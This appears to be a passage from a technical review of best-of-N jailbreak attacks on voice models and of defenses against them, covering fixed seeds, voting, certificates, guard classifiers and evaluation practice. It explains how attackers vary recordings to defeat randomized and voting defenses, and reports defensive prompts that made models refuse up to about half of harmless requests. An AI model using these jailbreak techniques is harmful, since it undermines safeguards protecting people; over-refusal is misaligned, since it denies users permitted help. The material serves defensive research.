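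That value of κ is only an illustration, because Levi didn't study jailbreaks. He found that either correlated attempts or unequal difficulty could reproduce the slow rise in success on mathematics and coding problems, so the overall curve isn't enough to tell which is responsible. For best-of-N sampling, unequal difficulty is the more natural explanation, since each attempt draws new changes independently of earlier ones and some requests are much harder than others.

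The jailbreak attempts aren't quite independent either. Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the original best-of-N study, acknowledge that calling its attempts independent is "not fully correct", because the software sent them in batches of 60 and stopped once it had a success. They consider this a minor correction that doesn't affect their theorems.

Grading errors can cause a larger distortion. Feng and colleagues treat each attempt as a draw from the whole chain of attacker, model and grader, so their q includes harmless answers that the grader wrongly flags. These errors build up over repeated attempts just as real successes do. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* leaves open how many of the extra successes from repeated sampling are real and how many are incoherent answers that the grader accepts, although its informal manual review suggests that many are real.

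## Does a fixed random seed or a vote over several copies solve the problem?

A randomized defense draws new random numbers for every submission, which gives a persistent attacker a new chance each time. A defender could instead reuse the same random numbers, but this does little against an attacker who varies the recording. The defender could also alter several copies of each recording and follow the majority of the model's responses, or answer only if the model answers every copy. But a majority vote can help an attacker whose recordings usually work.

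### Using the same random numbers every time

Software generates random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. A voice service could fix the seed so that every recording gets the same speed change and noise pattern. Sending a file again would then produce the same altered file.

Lucas and colleagues tested whether three published defenses for image classifiers still work without their randomness. They made a fixed-seed version of each defense and attacked both it and the original with optimized perturbations. One defense, diffusion purification, adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model. With fresh noise each time, the classifier labeled 88% of the attacked images correctly. With one fixed noise pattern it labeled 67% correctly, with two patterns used in turn it labeled 83% correctly, and with three it did as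 well as with fresh noise.

Randomized smoothing lost nothing once it voted over about five copies. A third defense adds noise and then moves the image toward what a trained model scores as typical, and its two versions performed almost identically. The researchers conclude that the protection comes from the denoising or the averaging, not from the attacker's inability to predict the noise. This fits most of their results, but the drop from 88% to 67% suggests that unpredictability contributes something to diffusion purification. All three defenses add noise to images, so the experiments don't show how a fixed change of speed or pitch would perform.

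Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) found similar evidence for speech in *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing*. They trained a voice model to respond the same way with and without added noise, then ran it without noise. Optimized jailbreaks, computed with full knowledge of the defense, succeeded 9.1% of the time, compared with 76.2% on the original model. An existing smoothing method that adds noise to the incoming audio only reduced the success rate to 24.4%, and it raised the word error rate from 7.4% to 9.8%. The noise-trained model's word error rate was 7.7%.

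A fixed seed for the audio changes isn't enough if the model still samples its answers at random. Hughes and colleagues sent each unaltered typed request 500 times at temperature 0, where the answers barely vary. The success rate stayed flat on every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro, so a nearly deterministic system prevents most of the gain from repeating the same request.

But a deterministic system also makes a successful jailbreak easier to reuse. When the researchers resubmitted typed jailbreaks at temperature 0, most either worked nearly every time or hardly ever. An attacker who finds a file that beats a fixed seed can keep using it and share it. Giving each account its own secret seed would make a shared file less likely to work for others, but an attacker with several accounts could try each file against several seeds.

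### What if the attacker changes the file?

Best-of-N sampling works even when the defender's change is fixed, because the attacker supplies the randomness. If the defender always applies the same change d, and the attacker applies a random change A to the audio x, the model receives d(A(x)), so each new A gives the attacker another chance. If 5% of the attacker's versions get past d, an attacker who tries 45 has about a 90% chance of at least one success. The chance is the same against fresh random changes with the same average success rate.

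The retests by Hughes and colleagues showed that even an inaudible difference between two files can change the outcome, so the attacker may not have to change much.

A service could also compute the seed from the recording with a hash function, which turns a file into a number and gives an unrelated number if even one bit changes. If the service also used a secret key, an attacker couldn't predict the noise. But the attacker could raise or lower any one of the 64,000 samples in our four-second question by the smallest possible step. That gives about 128,000 files that sound the same, and each gets its own seed and a new set of random changes, so computing the seed from the recording works no better against this attacker than using fresh random numbers.

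Computing the seed from the transcript would prevent this trick, because tiny edits to the waveform would rarely change the words. But the attacker's own changes of speed, pitch and background sound would still reach the model, as they do with any fixed seed. The attacker could also get a new seed by adding "please" to the request, since that changes the transcript.

### A majority vote

Suppose the defender makes five randomly altered copies of each recording, runs the model on all of them, and gives an answer only if at least three copies get one. Let q be the chance that a single altered copy gets a harmful answer. If the copies are independent, the chance that one submission succeeds is

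10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four or five copies get a harmful answer. The table compares this rule with a stricter one that requires all five copies to get an answer:

| Chance for one copy | At least three of five | All five |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.12% | 0.00003% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 50% | 3.1% |
| 60% | 68% | 7.8% |
| 98% (a harmless request) | 99.99% | 90% |

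At q = 5%, the majority vote cuts the chance of success per submission by a factor of more than 40, with almost no effect on harmless requests. However, an attacker who makes 1,000 submissions still has a 69% chance of succeeding at least once.

The vote makes the more likely outcome even more likely, so it helps the attacker when the attack succeeds on each altered copy more than 50% of the time. An optimized recording can exceed that rate. If each altered copy had the 68.2% success rate of the attacks designed around SpeechGuard's defense, a vote over five copies would raise the attacker's success rate to 81%.

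The calculation also assumes that the copies are independent, but they all come from the same recording. In the earlier model B, 96% of an attacker's versions never work and the other 4% work half the time. If the defender changes each copy so slightly that it behaves like the version it came from, the attack gets past the vote half the time with one of the 4% and never with the rest. The overall success rate is 4% × 50% = 2%, the same as without the vote. If all versions worked 2% of the time, as in model A, the vote would reduce the success rate to 0.008%.

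Larger changes make the copies less alike. Suppose a defender required two runs to agree. Going by the retests by Hughes and colleagues, about one success in seven would remain if both runs used the same file, but only about one in 67 if one run used a copy sped up by 10%. (The researchers changed the speed before applying the other augmentations, while a defender could only do so afterwards.)

### Voting defenses in practice

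The best-known voting defense for language models, *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023), works on text. It alters a small percentage of the characters in several copies of a prompt and automatically checks whether the response to each copy is a jailbreak. It then returns a response that agrees with the majority.

The defense worked very well against GCG, an attack that adds an optimized string of characters to a harmful request. Without a defense, GCG succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, two older open models. With more than six copies and randomly replaced characters, both rates fell below 1%. Against PAIR, which uses a language model to reword the request until it works, the defense cut the success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5 but only halved it on Vicuna and GPT-4.

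This difference makes sense, because an optimized string depends on its exact characters, while a persuasive wording still works after a few typing errors. A harmful request spoken openly is closer to the persuasive wording, because its meaning survives small changes to the sound, which leaves the defense no fragile signal to destroy.

Altering characters also makes ordinary prompts harder to understand. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters altered, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) calls this trade-off unfavorable and proposes changes that preserve the meaning. Mild audio augmentations already preserve the meaning, so a vote over altered recordings might interfere less with ordinary use, but a harmful request would also come through intact.

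*SmoothGuard* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a voting defense for models that take images or audio. It runs the model on the original input and nine noisy copies. It then converts the ten responses into vectors that represent their meaning, sorts them into two groups, and returns the most typical response from the larger group.

The researchers tested it only on images and left audio to future work. They used one optimized image per model, paired with many harmful typed requests. The average attack success rate fell from 41.4% to 23.5% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 3.5% to 1.8% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They did not report how often the models answered the same requests without the optimized image, so LLaVA might have answered some of the remaining 23.5% anyway. A vote can't correct those cases, because the larger group of responses would be harmful.

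### Answering only if every copy gets an answer

A defender can avoid the vote's weakness when q is above 50% by refusing whenever the model refuses any copy. An attack is then never more likely to succeed than it would be against a single copy. With five independent copies and q = 5%, a submission succeeds about 3 times in 10 million, and 1,000 submissions have a 0.03% chance of at least one success.

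Requiring the model to answer all five copies of a request makes harmless requests more likely to fail. If the model refuses each copy of a harmless question 2% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that it refuses at least one is about 10%. For a voice assistant that handles mostly harmless questions, this could matter more to users than the occasional jailbreak.

Both calculations again assume independence. If the model always refuses the same 2% of harmless questions, whatever the speed or pitch, requiring five answers causes no extra refusals. But similar copies also help the attacker. With model B and copies that behave like the version they came from, a submission succeeds 4% × 0.5⁵ = 0.125% of the time, which gives the attacker a 71% chance of success over 1,000 submissions. If the copies were independent, the same average success rate of 2% would give the attacker almost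 no chance.

An optimized recording that gets past each copy 60% of the time gets past all five 7.8% of the time, so an attacker who submits it 30 times has a 91% chance of succeeding at least once. The rule works best when the copies differ noticeably and each has a low chance of giving a harmful answer.

SmoothLLM offers a partial test of requiring every copy of a prompt to get a harmful answer before treating the prompt as a jailbreak, because a majority of two copies means both. With two copies and 10% of the characters replaced, GCG's success rate fell from 98.0% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52.0% to 3.1% on Llama 2. Robey and colleagues also tried this rule with more copies. If any copy got a safe response, the model answered the original prompt.

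This variant matched the undefended model on an instruction-following test, and the paper reports similar resistance to attacks. That resistance is hard to understand from the description, because the unaltered prompt is the one that contains the working jailbreak. A service that used unanimity for safety would have to refuse at that point.

### What does a smoothing certificate guarantee?

Some forms of randomized smoothing come with a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation below a certain size can change the result. Suppose the software adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every sample, and a classifier gives the same label with probability at least p, where p is above one half. The majority label then stays the same for every perturbation with a total length below

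R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

The total length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the samples. Φ⁻¹(p) is how many standard deviations above the mean a point must be for a share p of a bell curve to lie below it, which is 1 for p = 84% and 2.3 for p = 99%. Unlike a test against known attacks, the guarantee covers every perturbation of that size, including ones nobody has invented yet.

In *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) found that the guarantee covers only very small changes to audio. They certified a classifier that recognizes spoken keywords in one-second clips, using 10,000 noisy copies of each clip. With their strongest noise, 34 decibels below the speech, the median certificate covered perturbations 66 decibels below the speech. With their weakest noise, it covered those 84 decibels below the speech.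 For a classifier of environmental sounds, the median certificates covered perturbations 73 to 91 decibels below the signal.

The gap between 34 and 66 decibels arises because noise spread over 16,000 samples has a total length of about 126σ, while the certificate covers changes only up to a length of 3.2σ. That is the most that can be proved with 10,000 copies at the researchers' confidence level, and ten times as many copies would raise the limit only to about 3.8σ.

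The best of these certificates would cover some of the faintest attacks in SpeechGuard, which averaged 62 to 68 decibels below the speech. The attacks designed around SpeechGuard's defense averaged 10 decibels below the speech, so they had about 400,000 times the power that the certificate allows. Shamsaie and Modarressi also certified a version of their voice model. Their largest possible certificate covers perturbations with about 1/400 the power of the strongest attacks they tested. They call it a "guaranteed floor" and report it separately from the measured success rates, which come from the version that runs without noise.

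None of the five augmentations fits inside such a small region unless it is far too weak to notice. Turning the volume up by 1% adds a copy of the speech 40 decibels below the original, which is louder than the limit of 66 decibels below. Changing the speed makes an even larger difference. If a recording plays 1% faster, the sound a quarter of a second in arrives 2.5 milliseconds early. A 200-hertz tone is then half a cycle out of step, so the difference between the two waveforms is twice as large as the tone. A pitch shift has a similar effect, and any music a listener can hear clearly is also much too loud.

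Adding the noise to the spectrogram instead of the waveform doesn't solve this. Park and colleagues point out that the certificate then covers small changes to the spectrogram's values, and doesn't translate directly into a limit on changes to the sound.

Openly spoken requests raise a more basic problem because the certificate guarantees only that nearly identical recordings get the same result, whether that result is a refusal or a harmful answer. The same request in another voice, or with music behind it, is a different recording and needs its own certificate.

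Lucas and colleagues note that a fixed seed also invalidates the certificate, because the proof requires noise that is random to the attacker. In their experiments, however, knowing the fixed noise gave the attacker essentially no advantage once the defense used at least five copies.

SmoothLLM's guarantee, by contrast, depends on the assumption that an optimized string always fails once k or more of its characters have changed. Under that assumption, the guarantee gives the probability that the vote will stop the attack. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that it didn't hold. The attack's success rate declined gradually as they changed more characters, and one of their fitted curves for Llama 2 levels off at 1.3% instead of zero.

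They replaced the assumption with a weaker one that allows a small share of altered strings to keep working. In their example, an organization uses ten copies to stop a single submission of an attack with at least 95% probability. If the defense only just met that target and drew new changes each time, an attacker who sent the same prompt 45 times would have about a 90% chance of getting through at least once.

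### Who pays for the extra copies?

Voting over five copies takes about five times the computation for every request, including harmless ones. The service can run the copies at the same time, so users don't have to wait five times as long, but a service with a million requests a day would have to run the model four million more times a day.

In return, a majority vote at q = 5% raises the number of submissions an attacker needs for a 90% chance of success from 45 to about 2,000. That is worthwhile against an attacker who pays for each attempt or risks losing an account. At q = 60%, however, the vote helps the attacker, who reaches about 90% with two submissions instead of three.

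Robey and colleagues argue that the attacker has to do most of the computation, since GCG by default uses about 256,000 queries to create one string, while their defense usually needs at most 20. They describe this as a difference of five to six orders of magnitude, but 256,000 divided by 20 is 12,800, or about four orders of magnitude. The comparison also leaves out that an attacker can create a string once and reuse it, while the defender has to process extra copies of every prompt.

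Certificates require far more computation than a small vote. Shamsaie and Modarressi used 1,000 noisy runs for each certified decision, and Park and colleagues used 10,000. For our four-second question, 10,000 runs would mean processing about 11 hours of audio. Shamsaie and Modarressi's uncertified model needs only one run per request, but the extra noise made its training take about 1.4 times as long.

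## Which measures have reduced repeated-sampling attacks?

A voice service can defend against repeated attacks by lowering the probability q that each attempt succeeds, limiting the number of attempts, or stopping a harmful answer before it reaches the attacker. Researchers have published defenses of all three kinds but have rarely tested them against someone who keeps sending altered recordings.

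### A guard and an instruction

In their study of ten open voice models, Feng and colleagues ran every attack without a defense and then with each of two defenses. The first, VoiceShield, is a separate classifier that screens incoming audio. If it flags a recording, the user gets a fixed refusal and the voice model never processes the audio. The second is a defensive system prompt. With every recording, the model receives written instructions to refuse practical help with harmful acts but answer harmless questions about sensitive subjects normally.

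These are the average attack success rates, with the benign refusal rate (the share of harmless requests refused) in the last row:

| | No defense | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plain request | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Text jailbreak read aloud | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Role-play scenario | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Request hidden among harmless tasks | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
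| 20 voice versions | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| 20 waveform versions | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

VoiceShield almost eliminated the text jailbreaks but hardly affected the attack with 20 voice versions. Its training helps explain the difference. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier attached to Whisper's encoder and trained on 5,363 English clips. The malicious clips mostly contain attempts to manipulate a voice agent, such as telling it to ignore its instructions or reveal a password. The text jailbreaks use similar language, but a plainly spoken harmful question doesn't.

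The timing data from Feng and colleagues imply that VoiceShield blocked about 40 of the 200 plain requests, 100 of which were harmful. Judging by the rise in benign refusals, roughly 15 of the 40 blocked requests were harmless, so VoiceShield caught only about 25 of the 100 harmful requests, none of which the attacker had altered.

Most of the voice versions were also in languages the guard wasn't trained on. The waveform versions were all in English, but Ranjan and colleagues hadn't measured how well the guard works on audio with noise, compression or echoes. In their test, it missed only 7 of 300 malicious clips, 4 of which had heavy background noise.

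On two models, the waveform attack succeeded slightly more often with the guard than without it (15% against 13% on Phi-4-Multimodal). A guard that only blocks recordings can't help an attacker, so these increases probably come from small variations between runs or in grading. The 1.7-point drop for voice versions may also be partly noise.

The defensive prompt worked much better against repeated sampling, but it could greatly increase refusals of benign requests. The share of harmful requests that Audio Flamingo 3 answered in at least one voice version fell from 55% to 1%, while its benign refusal rate rose from 6% to 53%. The trade-off was better on MiDashengLM, where the attack success rate fell from 60% to 23% and benign refusals rose from 5% to 14%. On MOSS-Audio 4B, the prompt raised the voice attack's success rate from 12% to 22%.

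Some of the harmless requests touch on subjects such as drugs, violence or fraud, so the benign refusal rate would probably be lower for everyday questions. But the models refused nearly half of the harmless requests even though the prompt explicitly told them to answer such requests.

Cheng and colleagues tried a spoken version of the same idea, placing a recorded safety instruction before each request. The instruction lowered the attack success rate on every model they tested, though they call the remaining rates "concerningly high". They measured the reduction only for single edits, not for their attack with 32 versions of each request.

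### Why the average over all versions matters

Suppose an undefended model gives a harmful answer to each altered version of a request 10% of the time. With 20 independent attempts, the attacker has an 88% chance of at least one success. A guard that misses half of the altered versions lowers the chance per attempt to 5%, but the attacker still has a 64% chance over 20 attempts. A guard that blocks nine in ten altered versions leaves an 18% chance. If either guard always blocks the unaltered recording, a test using only that recording would give it a perfect score.

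An instruction can make the model less likely to comply with any version of a recording. If it lowers the chance of success per attempt from 10% to 0.5%, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts falls below 10%. A guard that blocked 95% of the versions at random would have the same effect. Whether a defense filters recordings or changes the model's response, its effectiveness depends on how much it lowers the average success rate over all the versions an attacker might send.

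The benefit shrinks as the attacker makes more attempts. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, about 460 attempts give a 90% chance that at least one succeeds. Feng and colleagues stopped at 20 attempts, so their results of 9.8% and 2.2% don't show how well the defensive prompt would work against thousands of recordings.

They also used synthetic speech and open models, and their attacks were not designed to get around either defense. Commercial services may have stronger safeguards, but an attacker who knew about a particular safeguard might succeed more often than these attacks did.

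### Training on hostile speech

Adversarial training teaches a model to refuse recordings that an attacker has altered. In *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats* (2025), Alexos, Peri and colleagues alternated this with training the model to answer harmless questions. In each round of adversarial training, they computed new perturbations optimized against the current model. They used only four hours of harmful speech, alongside 150 hours of harmless speech.

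The strongest attack on the larger of the two models succeeded on 28.8% of requests after adversarial training, compared with 51.5% after ordinary safety training. The test had only 66 synthetic requests, so the difference is 15 requests. The automated grader also flagged only 65% of the answers that human reviewers considered unsafe, so both success rates are probably too low.

This method makes each attempt with an optimized perturbation less likely to succeed, but Alexos and colleagues didn't test it against repeated random changes. The perturbations they tested were barely perceptible, while a change of speed or pitch alters nearly the whole waveform, so the method may not protect against such changes.

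Huang and colleagues had better results by training Qwen2-Audio to withstand small shifts in its internal activity. But a defense's score can depend heavily on the attacker's resources. When they gave the attacker a longer stretch of sound to optimize, the attack's success rate rose from 1.3% to 32.5%, still far below the 90% for ordinary safety training.

A more direct approach would be to apply consistency training, described earlier for text, to randomly altered recordings of harmful requests. The jailbreak training in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* used only 100 pairs of direct and disguised requests. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) calls for training data that would make refusals depend less on the speaker's emotion. No one seems to have published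 a test of such training against best-of-N sampling on audio yet.

### Asking another model to check the request

*Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense built specifically against best-of-N sampling, but only for typed requests. Before the main model answers, a second language model judges several times whether the request is dangerous or looks like a jailbreak. The system blocks the request if more than a third of the judgments are positive.

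The researchers tested this defense on requests that had already jailbroken an undefended model. It blocked all 1,045 examples from the original best-of-N study. In their own replication, it blocked 99.8% of 1,000 successful jailbreaks with Llama 3 8B as the judge, even though the same model had answered those requests. It blocked only one of 250 normal prompts.

Armstrong and colleagues expect their defense to make best-of-N sampling about 500 times harder, but not to stop it. On the curve fitted earlier to typed requests to GPT-4o, a 500-fold reduction in q would lower the attack's success rate at 10,000 attempts from 91% to about 33%.

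That estimate assumes the reduction is the same for every request. If the checker consistently misses a few requests, it offers no protection against those. With Llama 3 8B as the judge, the checker missed 2 of 159 harmful requests in their original wording. The researchers also didn't test an attacker who searches for wordings that get past both models.

A voice service could run a similar check on the transcript. Random changes to the waveform give an attacker many different recordings, but a good transcriber produces nearly the same words from most of them. In a sample of 160 waveform versions from Feng and colleagues, Whisper's average word error rate was 1.9%. The checker would therefore receive almost the same request at each attempt, giving the attacker few new chances to get past it. This advantage would be smaller if the audio were heavily distorted or if the attacker translated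 or rewrote the request.

*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) combines a transcript check with a detector for things a transcript leaves out, such as a child's voice or a scream. The system can check both incoming and outgoing audio, and its test set covers 17 languages. The paper reports better accuracy than Gemini 3 used as a guard, with nearly half the delay, but it doesn't measure how often an attacker could eventually get past the system.

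### Catching the harmful answer

An output classifier checks the model's answer before the user sees it. This is useful against random audio changes because they alter the request, while a harmful answer has much the same content with or without music in the request.

The classifier also makes each attempt less likely to succeed. If a request has a 10% chance of getting a harmful answer and the classifier independently misses 5% of harmful answers, only 0.5% of attempts succeed. If it catches every harmful answer to that request, further attempts don't help. A caught answer is also much stronger evidence of abuse than an ordinary refusal.

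The best evidence comes from text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with separate classifiers for requests and answers. The system raised refusals on a sample of real conversations by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that reads the request and the answer together. A first check that takes little computation sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The whole system adds only 3.5% to the computation, and it refused 0.05% of real traffic. We can't compare that rate directly with the 46.1% for the defensive prompt, because most real traffic isn't about sensitive subjects.

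Human testers didn't find a universal jailbreak that made the newer system answer all eight target questions in reasonable detail. But best-of-N sampling doesn't need a universal jailbreak, so a system could pass this test and still give away some answers. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated attacks have since defeated classifiers that had resisted human testers.

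OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes a voice service that checks both the user's speech and the model's reply during the conversation. The service can redirect or interrupt the reply, play a safety message or, in serious cases, end the call. If it interrupts too late, the user could hear part of a harmful answer. The system card doesn't report success rates for repeated sampling, although the human testing included audio-specific perturbations.

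### What 20 attempts cost

Sending 20 versions of a request takes longer than sending one, but not long enough to deter a determined attacker. Feng and colleagues measured an average of 58.5 seconds per request for 20 waveform versions and 74.8 seconds for 20 voice versions, compared with 3.3 seconds for one plain request. These times include preparing the audio, running the voice model and grading the answers. More than half of the time was spent on preparation, which an attacker can do before contacting the service. At the same pace, 7,200 attempts would take about six to seven and a half hours on similar equipment.

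A single role-play request took only 11.9 seconds, and without a defense it succeeded more often than 20 waveform versions.

A rate limit, which caps how many requests a user can make in a given period, would do little against the 20-attempt attack, because an ordinary conversation could include twenty short questions in a few minutes. It could slow much larger attacks. With a limit of 100 requests a day, one account would need 72 days to make 7,200 attempts, though an attacker with 72 accounts could make them in a day.

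Stopping an attacker after 100 attempts would help more than making them wait. Based on the curve fitted to typed requests to GPT-4o, this limit would hold the success rate to 55%, instead of the 91% expected at 10,000 attempts.

A service could limit repeated attempts without limiting ordinary use by suspending accounts after a certain number of refusals, say ten. An attacker with a 1% chance per attempt would have about a 10% chance of success before suspension, or 63% with ten accounts. A customer whose harmless requests the model refuses 2% of the time would reach ten refusals after about 500 requests on average. If the model refused 46% of their requests, as it did on the sensitive-topic test with the defensive prompt, they would reach ten after about 22 requests. A defense that refuses too much therefore also makes attackers harder to recognize by their refusals.

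OpenAI's developer documentation describes a system that counts high-risk requests. If a customer organization repeatedly sends them, OpenAI returns an error and a warning, and can cut off access if the requests continue, usually after seven days. That would be too slow on its own to stop an attack that takes a few hours. But OpenAI can also block an individual user after a clear violation, including on its live voice service, if the developer supplies a stable identifier for that user.

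The identifiers are optional, and OpenAI tells developers to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts. OpenAI says these restrictions may, for now, apply to suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, which leaves out many of the subjects in the jailbreak tests. GPT-Live has a similar measure for biological and chemical risks, which lets OpenAI end calls, make the service worse for users who repeatedly abuse it, and take action against them.

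### Recognizing the same request across accounts

If an attacker uses many accounts, a service can look for similar requests across those accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that groups related activity from different users and judges it together. The monitor adds little delay for most users, though the slowest 1% of requests take longer. It is meant to catch harmful projects that attackers divide between accounts, but the same approach could detect someone repeating one request.

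Sabolić and colleagues tested this for typed requests. Their system grouped messages by meaning, and once a group had five members, a second model judged whether the group as a whole looked like an attack. If it did, the system blocked every later message that joined the group. It stopped a standard best-of-N attack, but attackers who adapted to the defense got past it. (The researchers counted whether messages got through, without checking the answers.)

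Grouping limits the number of attempts without relying on account names, but it can also block other people's messages. In these tests, the system blocked 3.5% of harmless traffic, compared with 0.35% for a classifier that judged each message separately.

Grouping requests with similar transcripts should make Best-of-N sampling on audio relatively easy to detect, because random waveform changes leave the words almost intact. Voice versions in several languages would be harder to detect, since the system would have to recognize translations as the same request. Many customers also ask identical harmless questions, such as what the weather will be, so similarity alone isn't a good reason to block anyone.

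## How should a randomized audio defense be tested?

Researchers used random input changes to defend image classifiers years before anyone tried them on audio-language models. Several of these defenses did well in their inventors' own tests but failed when other researchers attacked them. The mistakes in those tests suggest what a good test of an audio defense needs.

### What happened to randomized image defenses

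One defense, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2018, resized each image by a random amount and added a random border before classifying it. Its inventors attacked it with perturbations computed for a small, fixed set of sizes and borders. The classifier still labeled 32.8% of the images correctly, and the inventors wrote that an attack covering many more random choices would be "computationally impossible". In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) carried out such an attack and reduced the accuracy to zero. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong in all ten runs, so they weren't relying on lucky draws.

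Their method averages over random transformations. Each transformation produces a different gradient, so a perturbation computed for one may fail on the next. The attacker therefore computes the gradient for many randomly chosen transformations at each step and follows the average. Directions that help with only a few transformations mostly cancel out, leaving those that help with most of them. The finished perturbation works for a typical transformation, so the attacker doesn't have to predict which one the defense will use.

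The same method defeated a defense that randomly switched off some of a network's internal units. Its inventors had tested it with attacks that took one step along the gradient from one random draw. Athalye and colleagues took many steps, averaging the gradient over ten draws at each step, and the network's accuracy fell to zero.

Averaging can also be too weak an attack. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, built a defense from 33 kinds of image transformation and used an automated search to make it as hard to attack as possible. On photographs in ten categories, it was 89.0% accurate without an attack and 70.8% accurate under the usual averaging attack. The researchers then designed an attack whose gradients varied less from draw to draw, which reduced the accuracy to 6.3%. Two models trained on hostile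 images, without random transformations, were still 33% and 37% accurate under attack.

The stronger attack made much less difference on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs, where it lowered accuracy from 33.8% to 29.9%. So the usual attack is sometimes nearly good enough, but a tester can't know that without trying a stronger one.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defenses in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* and found a stronger attack on every one, although most of the defenses' inventors had already tried adaptive attacks. One defense, designed for speech recognition, transcribed the beginning of a recording separately and checked whether the result matched the beginning of the full transcript. In the version hardest to attack, it cut the recording at a random point between 20% and 80% of the way through.

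The attackers optimized each recording for three cutting points at once, and the recordings also worked for the points in between. They got the transcript they wanted and fooled the detector every time. The largest change to any sample was typically 46 units on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 for an undefended recognizer. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that randomness rarely helps a defense unless there is a principled reason for it. They don't define "principled", but certified randomized smoothing would be a natural example, because the certificate's proof depends on the noise.

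### What should a test include?

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) provide a checklist for testing defenses and warn against following it mechanically. Much of the checklist applies to voice models, but repeated sampling requires some additions. None of the audio studies described so far ran all of the tests below.

The main result should be a curve showing the attack success rate at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, or as many as the service would allow a determined customer. A small number of random trials can easily miss a rare failure. Even a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing one that happens once in a billion, as Carlini and colleagues point out. Researchers should also publish the number of successes for each request, because the average success rate alone doesn't determine the risk from repeated attempts.

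Testers also need to submit the unaltered recordings as many times as the augmented ones, both with and without the defense. The defense makes new random changes to each repetition. If repetition succeeds more often with the defense than without it, the defense makes the model less safe.

Tramèr and colleagues found this problem in a randomized image classifier. It mislabeled unaltered test images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit an image until the classifier got it wrong. Averaging over more random draws would fix this, but each classification would take more computation.

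The next step is to test the defense without randomness. Carlini and colleagues advise first attacking it with one fixed set of random numbers. If an optimized attack fails even then, the attack is probably faulty, and its failure is little evidence that the defense works. Once the attack works, the tester can gradually bring the randomness back and check that the success rate falls. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked the randomized classifier, each hostile image of a handwritten digit worked about 90% of the time. With the random numbers fixed, the success rate reached 100%, so the remaining failures had come from random variation. A voice model may have two sources of randomness, the defense and the sampling of the answer, and testers should switch them off separately where the service allows it.

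Testers should report results separately for optimized perturbations and for openly spoken, augmented requests, because a combined figure depends on how many of each the test includes. Suppose a defense stops 95% of optimized recordings and none of the open requests. It would stop about 86% of attacks in a test with nine optimized recordings for every open request, but about 10% if the ratio were reversed.

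A model that can't understand its input will rarely give a useful harmful answer, so a low attack success rate means little without results for ordinary speech. Testers should measure the benign refusal rate, the word error rate and the share of harmless questions that get a useful answer, all with the defense at the strength used against attacks. If the defense's strictness is adjustable, Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the whole trade-off. They also note that where attacks are rare and do little harm, even a small loss of accuracy may be too much. It would also help to know how many harmless requests still fail on a second or third try, because customers, like attackers, get new random changes each time they repeat a request.

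Finally, the attacker in the test should know how the defense works. Carlini and colleagues let the defender keep each random draw secret, but assume that the attacker knows which changes the software makes and how often it makes them. For audio, this attacker could optimize recordings to survive those changes, as Peri and colleagues did for added noise. The attacker could also adjust the strength of their own random augmentations to suit the defense. To check that an optimized attack has run long enough, testers can run it for twice as long and see whether the success rate rises.

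Even a well-designed averaging attack may underestimate the danger, because it looks for an input that works on most draws, while a persistent attacker needs only one success. Sitawarin and colleagues say that counting any success among several trials may be more realistic in some settings and would call for a very different attack, but they leave that problem out of their study. Under a standard set of attacks, however, their defense's average accuracy dropped from 85.5% to 77.3% when they counted an image as a failure if the classifier got it wrong at least once during the attack. An audio test should therefore include both attacks designed for a single success and attacks designed for reliability.

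### Can a short test predict a long one?

Running a model thousands of times on every request takes a lot of compute. For the 159 requests in the original best-of-N study, 7,200 attempts at each would take about 1.14 million runs, while 1,000 attempts at each would take 159,000. Hughes and colleagues therefore tested whether they could predict the results of a long attack from its first 1,000 attempts.

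They fitted power laws to 100 simulated short attacks and extended the curves to predict success rates after more attempts. The predictions were off by an average of 2.5 percentage points for audio at 7,200 attempts and 4.4 points for typed requests at 10,000. They were useful because measured success rates on six commercial models rose by about 15 points on average between 1,000 and 10,000 typed attempts, so assuming that the curve had stopped rising would have produced a much larger error.

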